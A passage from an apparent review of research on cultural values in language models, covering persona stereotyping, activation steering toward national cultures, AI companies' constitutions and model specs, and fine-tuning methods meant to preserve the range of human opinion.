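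When asked what it is like to belong to their group, personas with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitators in 18 of 24 comparisons, non-binary personas in 16, and White personas in 23. Asked about immigration, GPT-4's persona with impaired vision mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", although people with impaired vision have opinions about immigration that are unrelated to their eyesight. The effect didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

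Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Writers rarely state their identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone describing blind people. The same is probably true of "a typical Zambian" in English text, although this experiment didn't cover nationalities.

They also found flattening in all four models. Across 100 replies to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five broad positions, and nearly every group of people gave more varied answers than its simulated counterpart. Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, didn't solve this, as GPT-4's replies turned into nonsense before their meaning became as varied as people's. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre helped somewhat, probably because names often appear beside text written by the people named.

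These models date from 2023, but Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as models learn by predicting online text. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives some support for that. It audited 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents and found that the models tend to err in the same direction. Mixing several companies' models therefore keeps the shared error and averages away the differences between respondents.

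Forecasting could reduce flattening, since the model has to predict the whole spread of answers. But Daryani and colleagues scored only each country's average position. A model that predicted every Chilean would give the average Chilean answer would have scored as well as one that correctly predicted how Chileans disagree.

Nationality personas change models' answers in ways that resemble clichés. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) tested four models with 110 nationalities and found that they attributed different emotions to the same event depending on the persona. In one example, the American persona reacted with anger and the Zambian one with sadness. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), several models moved to the political right when answering as an American, and often to the left as a Canadian. Those shifts may be accurate, since the two publics differ. A shift counts as a stereotype only if it exaggerates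 the real difference or applies to everyone in the group, and researchers need human answers to establish either.

Adaptation can also be superficial. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) describes a program that guessed which culture a story had been written for. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers hid the words associated with each culture. The models that wrote the stories had apparently changed the vocabulary but left much of the rest alone. For example, a story about a family in Amman might have the right names and food but a plot that could be set anywhere.

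### Could the models be reciting the survey?

The World Values Survey publishes its results, and many websites reproduce them, so a model that places Jordan correctly on the map may have been trained on that map. That isn't necessarily a flaw in a forecast, since a person would also look up the figures. But recalling published results would not help with a question nobody has asked or a group nobody has surveyed, where simulated answers would be most useful.

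The evidence on memorisation is indirect so far. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, no model could reproduce more than 4.7% of the survey's questions nearly word for word, and 22 of the 37 could reproduce none. Models that reproduced more questions didn't predict people's answers any better. This rules out one simple kind of memorisation, but a model could still have learned how each country answered a question without being able to reproduce its wording.

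The failures over time are more informative, because they suggest that the models had not stored the results of each survey. If they had, naming the year should have helped, and it hardly did. The models seem instead to have learned a general picture of each country, perhaps partly from articles about the survey. This picture has limits, since Eriksson and colleagues found that recent models understate how much everyday norms differ between named societies. But norms may be harder to predict than values, so the weaker results on norms don't prove that recall explains the better results on the map.

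Researchers will soon have a cleaner test. The survey's current wave is still under way, so they will be able to compare its results with forecasts from models whose training ended before the results came out.

### Steering inside the model

If a prompt fails to bring out what a model has learned, a developer can intervene more directly. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Activation steering* adds a fixed list, the steering vector v, to the activations h while the model is writing:

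h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built such vectors for 22 countries and regions. They fed small open models 4,334 statements about local customs and used a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to split the activations into features that people can interpret, such as one related to olive oil. They kept the features that best revealed which country a statement was about. The vector for a country strengthens the features typical of it and weakens those typical of the others.

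When creative writing prompts named no country, about 60% of the models' responses were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers then compared steered texts with texts from prompts that included "I am from" and the country's name. With Gemma-2-9B, the steered text was more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with the rest tied. It also mentioned rarer customs. Since steering taught the model nothing new, the model must have learned more about these cultures than a simple prompt brought out.

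However, language models judged these comparisons, and people from the countries might have disagreed. The method also needs a lot of data for each country. Khanuja and colleagues excluded every country with fewer than 500 recorded statements, which left Egypt as the only African country and Mexico as the only Latin American one. *YaPO* (2026) describes a variant that learns the vector from examples of preferred answers and reports better cultural alignment.

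Steering a model's values is harder than steering its use of local details. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten map questions into dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They compared a model's activations for the two choices and used the average difference as the steering vector. They tried to steer three small open models towards the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. On average, combining the vector with a description of the country brought the models closer to those positions than either did alone.

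But the vectors couldn't move a model along one axis of the map without moving it along the other. For each unit of intended movement, the models moved 0.72 to 0.81 units on the other axis. A developer who wanted more secular answers would also get answers with more emphasis on self-expression. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are correlated among real countries too, at 0.47. If the two axes had equal spread, a one-unit difference on one would go with a difference of about 0.47 on the other, so the link seems to be stronger in these models than among real countries. Steering also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 3 points for Qwen and nearly 8 for Gemma in the worst case.

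### Who has to do the steering

Prompts and vectors can both retrieve knowledge that a model's default answers don't reflect, so steering can fix part of the problem. Asking a recent model to predict how Jordanians or Kenyans see an issue is a reasonable start, but predictions about institutions and about change over time call for caution.

Relying on users to correct a model's defaults by naming a country puts the work on the people whom the defaults fit worst. A Dutch user can ask her question and get an answer that roughly suits her. A Jordanian user first has to realise that the answer leans towards someone else's values, and then know that "How would someone from Jordan see this?" tends to work better than "I am from Jordan". She can't use activation steering unless she runs the model herself. A company could add the country for her through standing instructions, but it would have to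 guess where she comes from and whether she wants the typical view of that place.

The user also needs a category that fits them. Tao and colleagues' prompt describes someone "born in" and "living in" the same country, which excludes migrants. A Kurdish woman in Istanbul could name Turkey and get the majority's view, which she may not share.

Naming an occupation instead of a country doesn't necessarily move a model's answers away from Western values. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) prompted five open models with 234 occupations. Answers became more secular for auditors, more traditional for pastors, and less inclined to self-expression for police officers, but nearly all stayed within the Western-leaning part of the map. The researchers didn't compare the answers with surveys of auditors or pastors, so it is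 unclear whether the shifts are accurate. The results suggest that a nurse in Amman who mentions her job but not her country would get answers based on a Western nurse.

Describing a person's values directly shifts a model's answers much further. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) generated 93,312 personas, one for each combination of ten attributes such as religiosity, trust and national pride. The personas' answers covered a far wider area of the map than the averages of real countries do. Some of this spread is expected, because individuals differ more than averages and the map is based on questions about many of the same attributes. When asked to give each persona a plausible home country, the model mostly chose countries in North America and Europe, most often the United States. A user could avoid national stereotypes by describing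 herself this way, but she would have to explain her views on God, authority and family before asking about her mother's care.

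## Written principles: telling a model which values to follow

A company can write down how its model should handle cultural differences and apply that text to every conversation, so that users don't have to describe their own values. Anthropic calls its document a *constitution*, and OpenAI calls its own a *model specification*, or Model Spec.

### How a written principle changes behaviour

The simplest method is a *system prompt*, text that a company places before the user's message. An instruction there such as "Respect the user's culture" would work much like a cultural prompt, except that the user may never see it. A system prompt does not change the model itself, so it does not carry over when another company builds on the same model.

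Principles can also shape training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer a request, criticise its answer using a written principle, and rewrite it. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picked which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human judgments of harmlessness in training the reward model. The rest of the process resembled RLHF. This method shifts much of the influence from the raters to whoever writes the principles, though a model still has to interpret them.

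A document can also guide the people who write and rate training examples. OpenAI intended the first draft of its Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), for this use, although the company was already working on ways for models to learn from the text directly.

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2021, in a paper known as PALMS (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society*). Solaiman and Dennison chose sensitive topics, wrote a desired position on each, and turned the positions into 80 short texts, mostly questions with answers. After GPT-3 was trained further on these texts, its answers matched the positions better and were less toxic, and the effect was stronger in larger models. So a tiny amount of text can noticeably shift the values a model expresses. Solaiman and Dennison took their positions largely from American and international human rights law and from Western movements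 for equality.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, among other sources, Apple's terms of service. It also included a principle favouring the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. A model could satisfy that principle in Jordan with bland, inoffensive answers that don't reflect anyone's opinion there.

### Asking the public

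*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public would write different principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. The team kept statements with broad support across opinion groups, merged duplicates and reworded the remaining statements as principles for training.

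The public constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and the needs of disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and maths tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. On OpinionQA, however, the two models reflected similar political views, even though about half the ideas in their constitutions differed.

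All the participants were American, so the experiment provides little evidence about which principles people in other countries would choose. The selection method also favoured statements that most people accepted, but a model serving many cultures needs guidance on matters where those cultures disagree.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used a more international group. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. About a third of them lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

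On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This average can hide differences between countries. If Americans agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the overall figure would still be 80%.

According to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass political targeting. Many wanted erotica for consenting adults too, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared and left their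 disagreements for later research. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these disagreements reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone".

### Contested values in the companies' documents

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

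GPT should approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely to please them. This amounts to steerable pluralism on request, so GPT should not take a typically Jordanian side in a dispute just because the user seems to be Jordanian.

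Other rules limit how far the model can adapt to a place. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives each instruction a level of authority. Contextual clues, such as the user's history, can override only the lowest level, guidelines. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localization may not override anything above that level, except to comply with the law. A national law can therefore change more of ChatGPT's behaviour than a national culture can. The limit on localization is one of the Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found unchanged in the October version.

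What counts as objective may vary by country. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI first tested its models' political neutrality in American English. The company acknowledged that bias can vary across cultures, but said early results showed the same main kinds of bias in other regions.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and judgment than on rules. It describes Claude as serving people across deep moral and political divides, somewhat like a mediator or civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones, though it should state clear facts plainly. Where ethical traditions conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to favour cooperation, compromise and terms that many different people could accept. It also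 warns Claude against making the world less diverse.

Models don't always meet these aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. Records of real conversations also show that the values Claude expresses vary with the language.

### One instruction, one family

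Suppose a company in Jordan runs a careers assistant with the system prompt "Respect the user's culture". A woman in Amman writes that she wants to accept a job in Berlin, but her parents have told her to refuse it. The assistant could advise her to obey her parents, help her negotiate with them, or tell her politely that the decision is hers.

Each reply could count as respectful. The instruction doesn't specify whether "culture" means the majority view in Jordan, her family's view, or the view of her friends who have moved abroad. She belongs to the culture as much as her parents do. The instruction would apply equally if her father asked the same assistant how to talk her out of going.

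The companies' documents don't resolve the conflict either. OpenAI wants GPT to follow relevant social norms, which gives the parents' wishes some weight, and to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, which favours the daughter. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT can point out consequences she may have overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as her decision. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to respect users' right to decide matters within their own purview, but the daughter and her parents disagree about whether this job is within hers.

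If the company uses the instruction in training instead of in a prompt, the model's defaults still determine what the instruction leaves open, because RLHF starts from the replies the model already tends to give. Suppose a second model scores replies for cultural respect. It gives three polite replies the same score and a fourth, which calls the parents backward, one point less. The middle column below applies the RLHF formula to these scores with β = 0.1. In the last column, the scoring model also slightly favors individualism and gives "it's your decision" an extra 0.2 points. The figures are invented.

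| Reply | Before training | Even scores | Slight lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey your parents | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Negotiate with them | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| It's your decision | 60% | 63% | 93% |
| Your parents are backward | 5% | 0% | 0% |

With even scores, training removes the insult, but the model is still six times as likely to favour the daughter's choice as obedience. With the slight lean, a principle about respecting culture makes the model more individualist. Such a bias is plausible, since OpenAI warned that the model it used to apply the Spec had earlier training on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the text.

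A more precise instruction would leave less to the defaults. "Help the user find a solution her family can accept" clearly favours negotiation, but whoever writes it decides how much say the parents should have. Worked examples can also help if they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do when principles really conflict.

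### Mirroring people's values or setting a floor

Most companies would accept either position in the disagreement discussed so far, but they would refuse to promote some other widely held values. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and that about 30% of adults consider physical punishment necessary. They also calculate that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. A model that mirrored each population would have to endorse such views wherever they prevail.

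The argument for mirroring is that a company has no mandate to correct other people's morals. If it can overrule Jordanians on homosexuality, it might next overrule them on duties to parents. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) raise a milder version of this concern in the journal edition of their study of GPT-3's summaries, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. They argue that there is no single moral canon for a global AI system, and that making one tradition universal may entrench norms that already dominate. But they reject relativism. In their view, conflicting values can be legitimate, and some can still be more coherent or inclusive than others.

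Kazeev and Phan want a model to meet basic standards before it adapts to users. This "floor" requires it to pursue competence while being factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, a model should adapt its language and manners to the user, and its advice where populations make different but legitimate trade-offs. It should not help someone pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal. The floor wouldn't settle the case in Amman, because Kazeev and Phan treat individualism and collectivism as a legitimate trade-off. They call career advice that assumes a collectivist user is individualist "incompetent, not principled".

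We can resolve part of this dispute by separating describing opinions from acting on them. A student who asks what Jordanians think about homosexuality should get an accurate answer that includes the majority's disapproval, as the floor itself requires. The model doesn't need to adopt the majority's view to advise a gay man in Amman, but its advice may well need to account for how his family and the law could treat him.

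Critics reply that the floor also comes from a particular tradition, the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence belongs to a tradition, but argue that each standard has an external test. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, and honesty against the model's own internal estimates. Lawfulness can be checked by whether authorities apply rules predictably, whatever the rules contain.

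This defence is strongest for accuracy. Competence depends on which outcome counts, which Kazeev and Phan define by the user's goal, or treat as another trade-off when the goal is disputed. The floor also seems too weak to exclude everything they want it to. Accuracy rules out calling homosexuality an illness, but no benchmark can test the belief that it is a sin. They write that values such as gender roles have no external test, but they also make the lack of such a test part of their criterion for a legitimate trade-off. Hitting children at home remains legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so lawfulness doesn't help much there, and the case against it has to rest on evidence of harm.

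A principle of equal rights would exclude more of these views, but it is also more open to charges of cultural bias. Johnson and colleagues note that critics say even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights privileges Western liberal values. But a principle's origin doesn't show that it is wrong, and the people who most need a right are often a local minority to whom the majority would deny it.

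### Who decides what is reasonable?

Overton pluralism leaves the choice to the user, but this doesn't avoid the dispute. If an answer is reasonable whenever significant parts of the population agree with it, the answers offered to the user depend on which population that means and how large a part is significant.

Suppose a developer tells a model to include any view held by at least 10% of people in the user's country. A user in Chile would then see the view that adult children have no duty to care for ailing parents, but a user in Chengdu would not, because hardly anyone in China holds it. With a worldwide threshold, the user in Chengdu might see it too, but the model would also have to present hostility to homosexuality as a reasonable position in Sweden. The developer could exclude that position as hateful, but would then be using a floor.

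For now, AI companies decide which values their models follow. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor, give reasons for it, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. OpenAI publishes its Spec, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. Its 2025 exercise shows that it can still reject a popular proposal, sometimes for good reasons. A binding public vote would reduce the company's power, but the result would depend on the rule for combining votes. Someone would also have to decide who can vote, such as whether only Jordanians should vote on how the model advises people in Jordan.

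## Training experiments: teaching one model to represent many groups

A developer can train a model on answers from the people it should represent, such as survey responses from Jordan and Chile, instead of relying on written principles. This training has to cover many groups without making the model's answers for them all alike. It often starts from an assistant whose answers have already lost much of their variety.

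### What ordinary post-training does to variety

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, 50 times each. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

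Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores mean little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

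To find out how much post-training contributes, researchers compare a model before and after it. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, did this with Llama 3.1, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters, and Tulu 3, an assistant built from it. Each prompt described a real World Values Survey respondent, including their values and religion, and asked how that person would answer a question. For each country and question, Ziaei then calculated

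spread retained = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

The pretrained model scored 1.22, so its answers varied somewhat too much. Supervised fine-tuning cut this spread by about half, to 0.59, and it was 0.60 after two further stages of training. Over the whole process, the share of correct predictions on this task rose only from 50.3% to 50.6%.

Training stages other than RLHF can therefore narrow a model's answers, as Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also found with default examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two models that went through the same three stages. The reasoning model lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, and the instruction-following model lost most in preference training. Some of this loss is desirable. On a set of school maths problems, the reasoning model kept only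 36% of the original variety after the supervised stage but got 92% of the answers right.

Narrow default answers would matter less if a model could still take another view on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models could do so after training three of them to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The training questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options. The models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

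When the models failed to take the other side, it was mostly because they could no longer recognise which option expressed it, and seldom because they refused. Training them only to recognise the two sides restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged. A model trained hard enough to tell the woman in Amman that the decision is hers might struggle to explain her parents' view if she asked. Commercial post-training combines many aims, so although this experiment shows what one-sided training can do, it doesn't show how much such training has affected any commercial assistant.

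### Six models trained on survey answers

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested whether training a model on survey answers from many countries makes it represent those countries better. They used 31 World Values Survey questions and 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China, Uruguay and the United States. They used the answers of 20 people from each country for supervised fine-tuning and those of another 80 for testing. Each prompt was in English and gave a person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

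They scored agreement between two answers, a and b, on a scale with k ordered options as

agreement = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1)

For questions without ordered options, agreement is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. *Alignment* is the average agreement between the model's answers and those of the real people it imitates. *Diversity* is one minus the average agreement between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100.

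Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. The table shows how the variety of their answers changed when the training data included all 14 countries. The majority-choice rate is the share of answers that match the most common human answer.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Majority-choice rate before (%) | Majority-choice rate after (%) | Options used before | Options used after |
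|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 40.9 | 47.6 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 40.8 | 57.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 41.6 | 56.5 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 38.5 | 52.3 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40.2 | 54.8 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | | 50.0 | | 3.61 | |

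After fine-tuning, five of the six models gave the majority's answer more often than people do. Qwen2.5 and Gemma gave the same answer to a question for almost everyone, whichever country the prompt named. Training again without the American and Australian answers gave similar results, and Gemma's diversity fell to 0.5.

The models didn't always choose the majority's answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models gave "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is a cautious choice because it is close to most people's answers. But since more than half of people chose "somewhat", always giving that answer would have been closer on average, so the models' choice looks more like an error.

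Training had mixed effects on the groups that the models matched poorly. For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6, but three other models improved. When the training left out the American and Australian answers, alignment with this group fell for all six models.

### How a score can reward flattening

Alignment scores of this kind favour a model that ignores minorities. Suppose 60% of a group answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and nothing in the prompt shows who belongs to which side. If a model says yes with probability q, the chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen member is

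0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

A model that matches the group's split has q = 0.6 and scores 0.52. A model that always answers yes scores 0.60, gaining eight points by never giving the answer that 40% of the group chose. If two countries both have this split, randomly chosen people from each will disagree 48% of the time, but the always-yes model will give the same answer for both.

Ziaei's results show how much a model can gain this way. Giving the most common answer to each question across all countries was correct 52.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Giving each country's most common answer was correct 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the 16 models tested, even though this method gives the same answer for everyone in a country.

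However, the score alone can't explain the results in *Aligned but Flattened*, because the models didn't train on it. Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, rewards a model for matching the 60–40 split in its data. But Zhang and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of zero, where even a model that had learned the split perfectly would answer yes for everyone. Even an excellent model may therefore be unable to match the human diversity of 37.9 under this test.

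The original models gave more varied answers at the same temperature, but some of that variety may have been caricature. The prompt told them to convince readers that the described person had chosen the answer, which encourages a model to exaggerate differences between groups.

Ziaei tested whether a higher temperature would restore the variety in two other models fine-tuned on survey answers. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of one model's answers and 7.1% of the other's, and brought neither model closer to the human distribution. Both models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers and can make it favour that answer much more strongly than the data do. The result therefore may not apply to models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

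Zhang and colleagues propose a deeper cause, which they call a *low-rank bias*. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a model's internal activity can vary. They suspect that fine-tuning can use only a few of these directions, so the model keeps the strongest pattern in the data and drops finer differences between cultures. As evidence, they listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question, before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, less than 10% of the neurons on the original list were also on the later one, and for most models the number of new neurons was less than half the number on the original list.

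This is suggestive, but a count of active neurons doesn't measure rank. Using fewer neurons may also be a result of giving everyone the same answer rather than its cause. The researchers don't claim that their analysis proves a cause. A simpler explanation is the training data. The test used new people but the same 31 questions as training, so a model could do well by learning one common answer to each.

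### Fine-tuning that brings a model closer to a culture

Cultural fine-tuning can work well for teaching a model values that most people in a country share. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 Sri Lankans in Sinhala, Tamil and English and kept 40 values that more than half endorsed, such as hospitality and modesty. They turned Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 short scenarios in English, each with an explanation of how it supported one of the values, and translated them into Sinhala. They then trained three open models on most of this material, mixed with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala.

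Each of the test's 1,000 items had two statements, and the model had to decide whether one, both or neither was justifiable by Sri Lankan values. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 61.0% to 86.3% correct when training adjusted all its parameters. Its accuracy in Sinhala rose from 49.1% to 80.1%.

Part of this gain came from learning to follow the format. Before training, 18.2% of the model's replies were invalid, and afterwards none were. Counting only valid replies, its accuracy before training was about 75%, so its judgment seems to have improved by roughly 12 points. Aya Expanse got worse after a lighter form of training, falling from 73.4% to 56.9%. Gemma 4, a larger model with no Sri Lankan training, scored 95.3%, which suggests that many of the values are not distinctively Sri Lankan.

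The researchers built the data from majority values and always explained how a scenario supported the value, so the model had little chance to learn where Sri Lankans disagree. They also used no Tamil in training. A Tamil-speaking user with a minority view might get little benefit from a model that scores well on this test.

Training one model for several countries can work at least as well as training a separate model for each. Xu, Leng and colleagues tested this with a method called CultureSPA, which needs no new survey data. They asked Llama 3 roughly 13,000 generated questions, with and without naming each of 18 countries, and trained it on the answers that changed. One model trained for all 18 countries scored 67.3 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 66.8 for separate models and 66.2 for prompting alone. The gains are small, and the score compares the model only with each country's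 majority answer, so it doesn't measure whether the model reflects the range of views within a country.

Correcting a model for one group can make it worse for another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the most common answers of the five groups it matched worst, all American. They left out every question on religion and then tested the model on how important God is to people. Its average distance from the five groups fell by 16.8%, but it now matched older Chinese people worst. Americans rate the importance of God at 6.7 out of 10 on average and Chinese people at 2.8, so raising the model's ratings for every group would produce this pattern. The test used only one question, so other subjects might not show the same effect.

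Even training a separate version of a model for each country doesn't necessarily preserve the differences between them. *PLURAL* (2026), a paper on a data set for aligning models with national values, reports that direct preference optimization (DPO) moved each version toward its country's values. The versions still differed from one another less than the countries do, although the data contained clear differences.

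### Training on the whole split

If the aim is distributional pluralism, a developer can make people's shares of the answers the training target. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model with one billion parameters to minimise

loss = −Σ P(y) log Q(y)

summed over all the questions and their options. P(y) is the share of people who chose an option and Q(y) is the probability the model gives it. For the group that splits 60–40, the loss is 0.67 if the model matches the split and 1.85 if it says yes 99% of the time. This target penalises the very behaviour that the alignment score rewards.

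Jo trained the model on American opinion polls with about 1,500 questions. On questions the model hadn't seen, training cut the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the single best temperature for the untrained model only reduced the distance to 0.17. When Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, its answers on other topics improved in nearly every case. Training on politics, for example, considerably improved its answers about trust in institutions.

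The side effects were harder to predict. Training on the polls made the model worse at multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. Its fit to people's answers improved much less than it had with the polls, and after this training it often left stories unfinished and told jokes without the punchline.

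Every answer in the polls came from the United States, and the questions didn't mention the country. The model therefore learned the distribution of American answers as its default, and a developer who used this method on a commercial assistant could make it lean further toward Western views. Training a model to represent other countries too would require answers from those countries, with each question labelled by country.

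*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains one model to represent many populations and individuals. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, several of whom helped name the three kinds of pluralism, gathered more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, poems and random numbers. Each training example starts with a description, such as the traits of a survey respondent, followed by outputs in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it.

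The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. It then has to adjust its predictions as it sees more outputs. For example, after seeing that a respondent goes to church weekly and opposes divorce, it should change its prediction for the question about ageing parents. The researchers train for only one pass through the data, which makes the model less likely to memorise particular answers.

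The researchers started from three pretrained models and compared the trained versions with the originals and with the original developers' own assistants. The test data came from sources not used in training. In the table, distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's answers and people's answers in GlobalOpinionQA, where 0 means the distributions are identical. Accuracy is how often a model correctly predicted a person's next World Values Survey answer from their earlier ones.

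| Model | Distance: pretrained | Distance: assistant | Distance: Spectrum Tuning | Accuracy: pretrained (%) | Accuracy: assistant (%) | Accuracy: Spectrum Tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 41.6 | 39.4 | 41.7 |

The assistants matched people's opinions much worse than the pretrained models did. Spectrum Tuning mostly avoided this loss. In 21 comparisons of distributions, the tuned models beat the pretrained ones in ten, matched them in ten and did worse in one. Spectrum Tuning also made the models far more usable by raising the probability they put on valid answers from about half to above 90%.

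These models did worse than ordinary assistants on tests with a single correct answer, and often ignored instructions such as answering in five words. The survey results are also averages over many questions, so they don't show whether the model represents Jordanians as accurately as Americans.

Training a model to match the distribution of human answers can also fail. Ziaei fine-tuned a Qwen model by reinforcement learning with a reward meant to favour the right distribution. The spread of its answers fell from 73% of the human spread to 21%, although it predicted individual answers more accurately. Ziaei had more success by sometimes replacing the answer of a model fine-tuned on survey data with one from an unaligned model. On held-out data, this raised the spread from 51% to 62% of the human level, but for Nigeria it was still only 36%.

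Dierking and colleagues suggest letting the developer choose how often each view appears. Their method, *stance-distribution matching*, trains for high reward while keeping the shares of the different views close to a target. If the target has to be met exactly, the best policy is

new probability of a reply = its probability under RLHF × target share of its view / RLHF share of its view

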